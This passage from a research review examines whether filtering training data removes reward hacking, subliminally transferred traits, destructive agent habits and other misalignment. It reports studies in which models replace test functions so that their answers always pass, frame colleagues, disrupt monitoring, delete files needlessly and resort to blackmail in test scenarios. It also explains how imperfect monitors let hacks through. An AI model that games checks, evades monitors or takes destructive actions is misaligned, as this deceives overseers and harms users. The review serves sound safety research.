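Other researchers have reproduced the link between hacking and misalignment, though not always as strongly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that openly available models learned to hack in most settings but didn't become consistently misaligned. In one of the worst runs, the model misbehaved in 65% of tests that gave it a chance to frame a colleague, but in only 4% of tests of whether it would disrupt monitoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reproduced the link, in a simpler environment.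 These replications support the original finding about hacking, but they are not evidence about the filtered retraining.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025 with an experiment on lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and investigate when it works:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
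2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes generates statements that it loves cats. A filter can't find the examples that cause this by their meaning, because the numbers have nothing to do with animals.

One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are linked inside the network, so making certain digits more likely can also make an unrelated word more likely. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work found that the effect depends on the tokens where teacher and student would predict differently, and that masking those tokens during training eliminates it. Masking can therefore remove a trait that survives the filtering of whole examples, at least when developers can identify the right tokens.

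The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank and α controls the size of the correction. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use. When Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the students mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when they updated all the weights instead. They suggest that at some ranks, the student can match the teacher's digits only through a change that also shifts its preferences.

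The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed that prompt.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also notes that subliminal learning does not appear when teacher and student come from different original models, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as brittle. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain everything that happened with the GPT-4o-mini data, since the solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o. But hacking increased most in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

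### An agent that learns to delete things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent's habits can pass through a filter too. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something, such as a file that contained an exploit. The teacher then produced 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories and writing reports.

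The filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete", "remove", "wipe" or "clean". In three runs it kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans. The researchers trained a student on the remaining plans and gave it 100 tasks where deletion was possible but not necessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file. When teacher and student were based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

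Individual runs varied widely around that average, from 8.8% to 59.8%. Some of the increase comes from the training format. To measure this, the researchers trained other students on data from a teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions. When agents could investigate before acting, the format's effect disappeared, but the learned preference for deletion remained. In that setting, 33.9% of the student's attempts destroyed something irreversibly, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

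The transfer may not have been entirely subliminal. Destructive choices also increased when the student came from a different model family than the teacher, which subliminal learning would not predict. Training in general may account for some of that increase. The filter could also leave a pattern across the whole dataset that isn't visible in any single plan, and Dang and colleagues found that checking plans one at a time with a language model didn't prevent the transfer. All the students were trained with LoRA, so the effect might not occur when developers update all the weights.

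### Screening out hacks during reinforcement learning

The previous experiments filtered a finished dataset. A developer can also exclude hacks during training, before they become common. Researchers tested this in 2025 by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model could replace the function that tested its answer with one that always passed. Without any intervention, the model found the loophole within about 100 training steps and ended up hacking 79% of the time.

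The researchers compared screening, which excludes flagged attempts from the training update, with a penalty, which keeps them in but lowers their reward. With a perfectly accurate monitor, screening reduced hacking to 0.9% and the penalty reduced it to about zero. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, so excluding hacks did not prevent the model from learning the real task.

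Screening worked less reliably with worse monitors. The researchers reduced the perfect monitor's accuracy to 90% and 70% by flipping some of its labels, and tested a language-model judge that was right only about half the time during training. At lower accuracy, more runs learned to hack, especially with screening. With the judge, two of the three screening runs learned to hack, while the penalty still gave some protection. Most runs either stayed almost free of hacking or reached hacking rates of 40 to 60%, and accuracy did not have a statistically significant relationship with the final hacking rate. Lower accuracy more clearly reduced the number of problems the model solved.

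A simple calculation shows why a monitor can work for a while and then fail. Take a monitor that wrongly classifies one attempt in ten:

| Stage | Hacks per 1,000 attempts | Honest correct answers | Hacks after screening | Honest correct answers after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 200 | 2 | 180 |
| Late | 600 | 100 | 60 | 90 |

Early in training, almost all the rewarded attempts are honest. Once hacking is common, the same monitor lets through two hacks for every three honest correct answers. Screening also leaves fewer attempts in each update, so the remaining hacks have more influence. The researchers saw this in one run where the monitor excluded more than half of the attempts.

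Screening left part of the strategy in place even when the monitor caught every successful hack. The monitor flagged an attempt only if the answer was wrong and the replacement test passed it. Attempts that replaced the test but also solved the problem correctly stayed in the training data and earned a reward. These attempts became more common during training under screening, but the penalty mostly prevented this increase.

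### Replacing bad examples instead of deleting them

Deleting bad examples from a dataset doesn't show the student what to do instead. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting bad examples to replacing them with good answers to the same requests. One set of students trained on ordinary conversations mixed with bad medical advice, which made them give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Another set trained on ordinary data and 605 examples of reward hacking. In each case, Epifano deleted or replaced a random quarter of the bad examples.

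| Treatment of a quarter of the bad examples | Misaligned answers after medical training | Reward-hacking score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 28.5% | 63.5 |
| Deleted | 26.8% | 63.3 |
| Replaced with good answers | 19.5% | About 42 |

The original model had a reward-hacking score of 20.9, so replacing a quarter of the hacks undid about half of the damage, while deleting the same share did almost nothing. Deletion left more than 450 hacks in the data, evidently enough to teach the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show what deleting all the hacks would have done.

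Rosser and Lee came closer to complete removal in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Then, for each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for the misalignment.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
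|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Estimated influence on the behaviour | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Filtering can therefore remove an unwanted disposition when the examples that teach it are easy to identify. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also reports significantly reducing a model's new tendency to comply with harmful requests by tracing it to particular training examples and removing them.

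The same methods mostly failed when Rosser and Lee applied them to seven broad behaviors that a model had learned from ordinary fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible for a behavior generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar result. Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on a stronger Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts, and the student inherited a tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts barely changed the student's behaviour, but replacing the stronger model's answers to them with another model's removed the trait. The same was true of blackmail in an artificial test scenario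 when the researchers dropped the 5% of prompts that involved role-play or replaced the answers to them. The replacement answers probably gave the student a different way to behave in those situations, whereas deletion left it to generalise from the stronger model's other answers.

### Why might a bad habit survive when a rare skill is lost?

Filtering for error-free demonstrations can remove every example of recovering from an error, and filtering for successes can remove most examples of a skill that the expert needs only in hard tasks. But a tendency to hack can survive a filter designed to remove it, possibly because a disposition can influence almost every demonstration, while a skill may appear in only a few.

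In the invented hacking example above, the model considers hacking in 560 of 1,000 attempts and hacks in 280 of them. The filter removes those 280 but leaves the other 280, from which the student can still learn to consider hacking. A filter for error-free demonstrations happens to remove the attempts that contain recoveries, while this one removes only the attempts in which the disposition led to a hack.

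This explanation is an inference, since none of these experiments put a disposition and a rare skill through the same filter. Several results fit it:

- Half of the honest solutions in the GPT-4o-mini experiment still mentioned a test case.
- Attempts to replace the test became more common even when perfect screening excluded every successful hack.
- Training on programming problems alone brought out most of the seven broad habits that Rosser and Lee studied, though some only weakly. It did not increase refusals, the main habit that filtering could reduce.
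- The risky financial advice came from one identifiable set of examples, and removing nearly all of it eliminated the misalignment.

Knowledge can also be concentrated in a small part of the data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data before training models from scratch. This cut the models' accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing, without reducing their useful abilities.

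One of Rosser and Lee's results fits less well with the idea that the number of visible traces decides what survives filtering. Their model learned to tell users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the training examples contained wording of that kind. If the idea were right, this habit should have been easy to remove, but removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce it at all.

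Rosser and Lee suggest that many such habits were already in the model, and that fine-tuning only encouraged it to act like an assistant that has them. If so, almost any assistant-like data could bring them out. Rosser and Lee tested this by starting from an earlier version of the model that had seen much less assistant-like text. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings.
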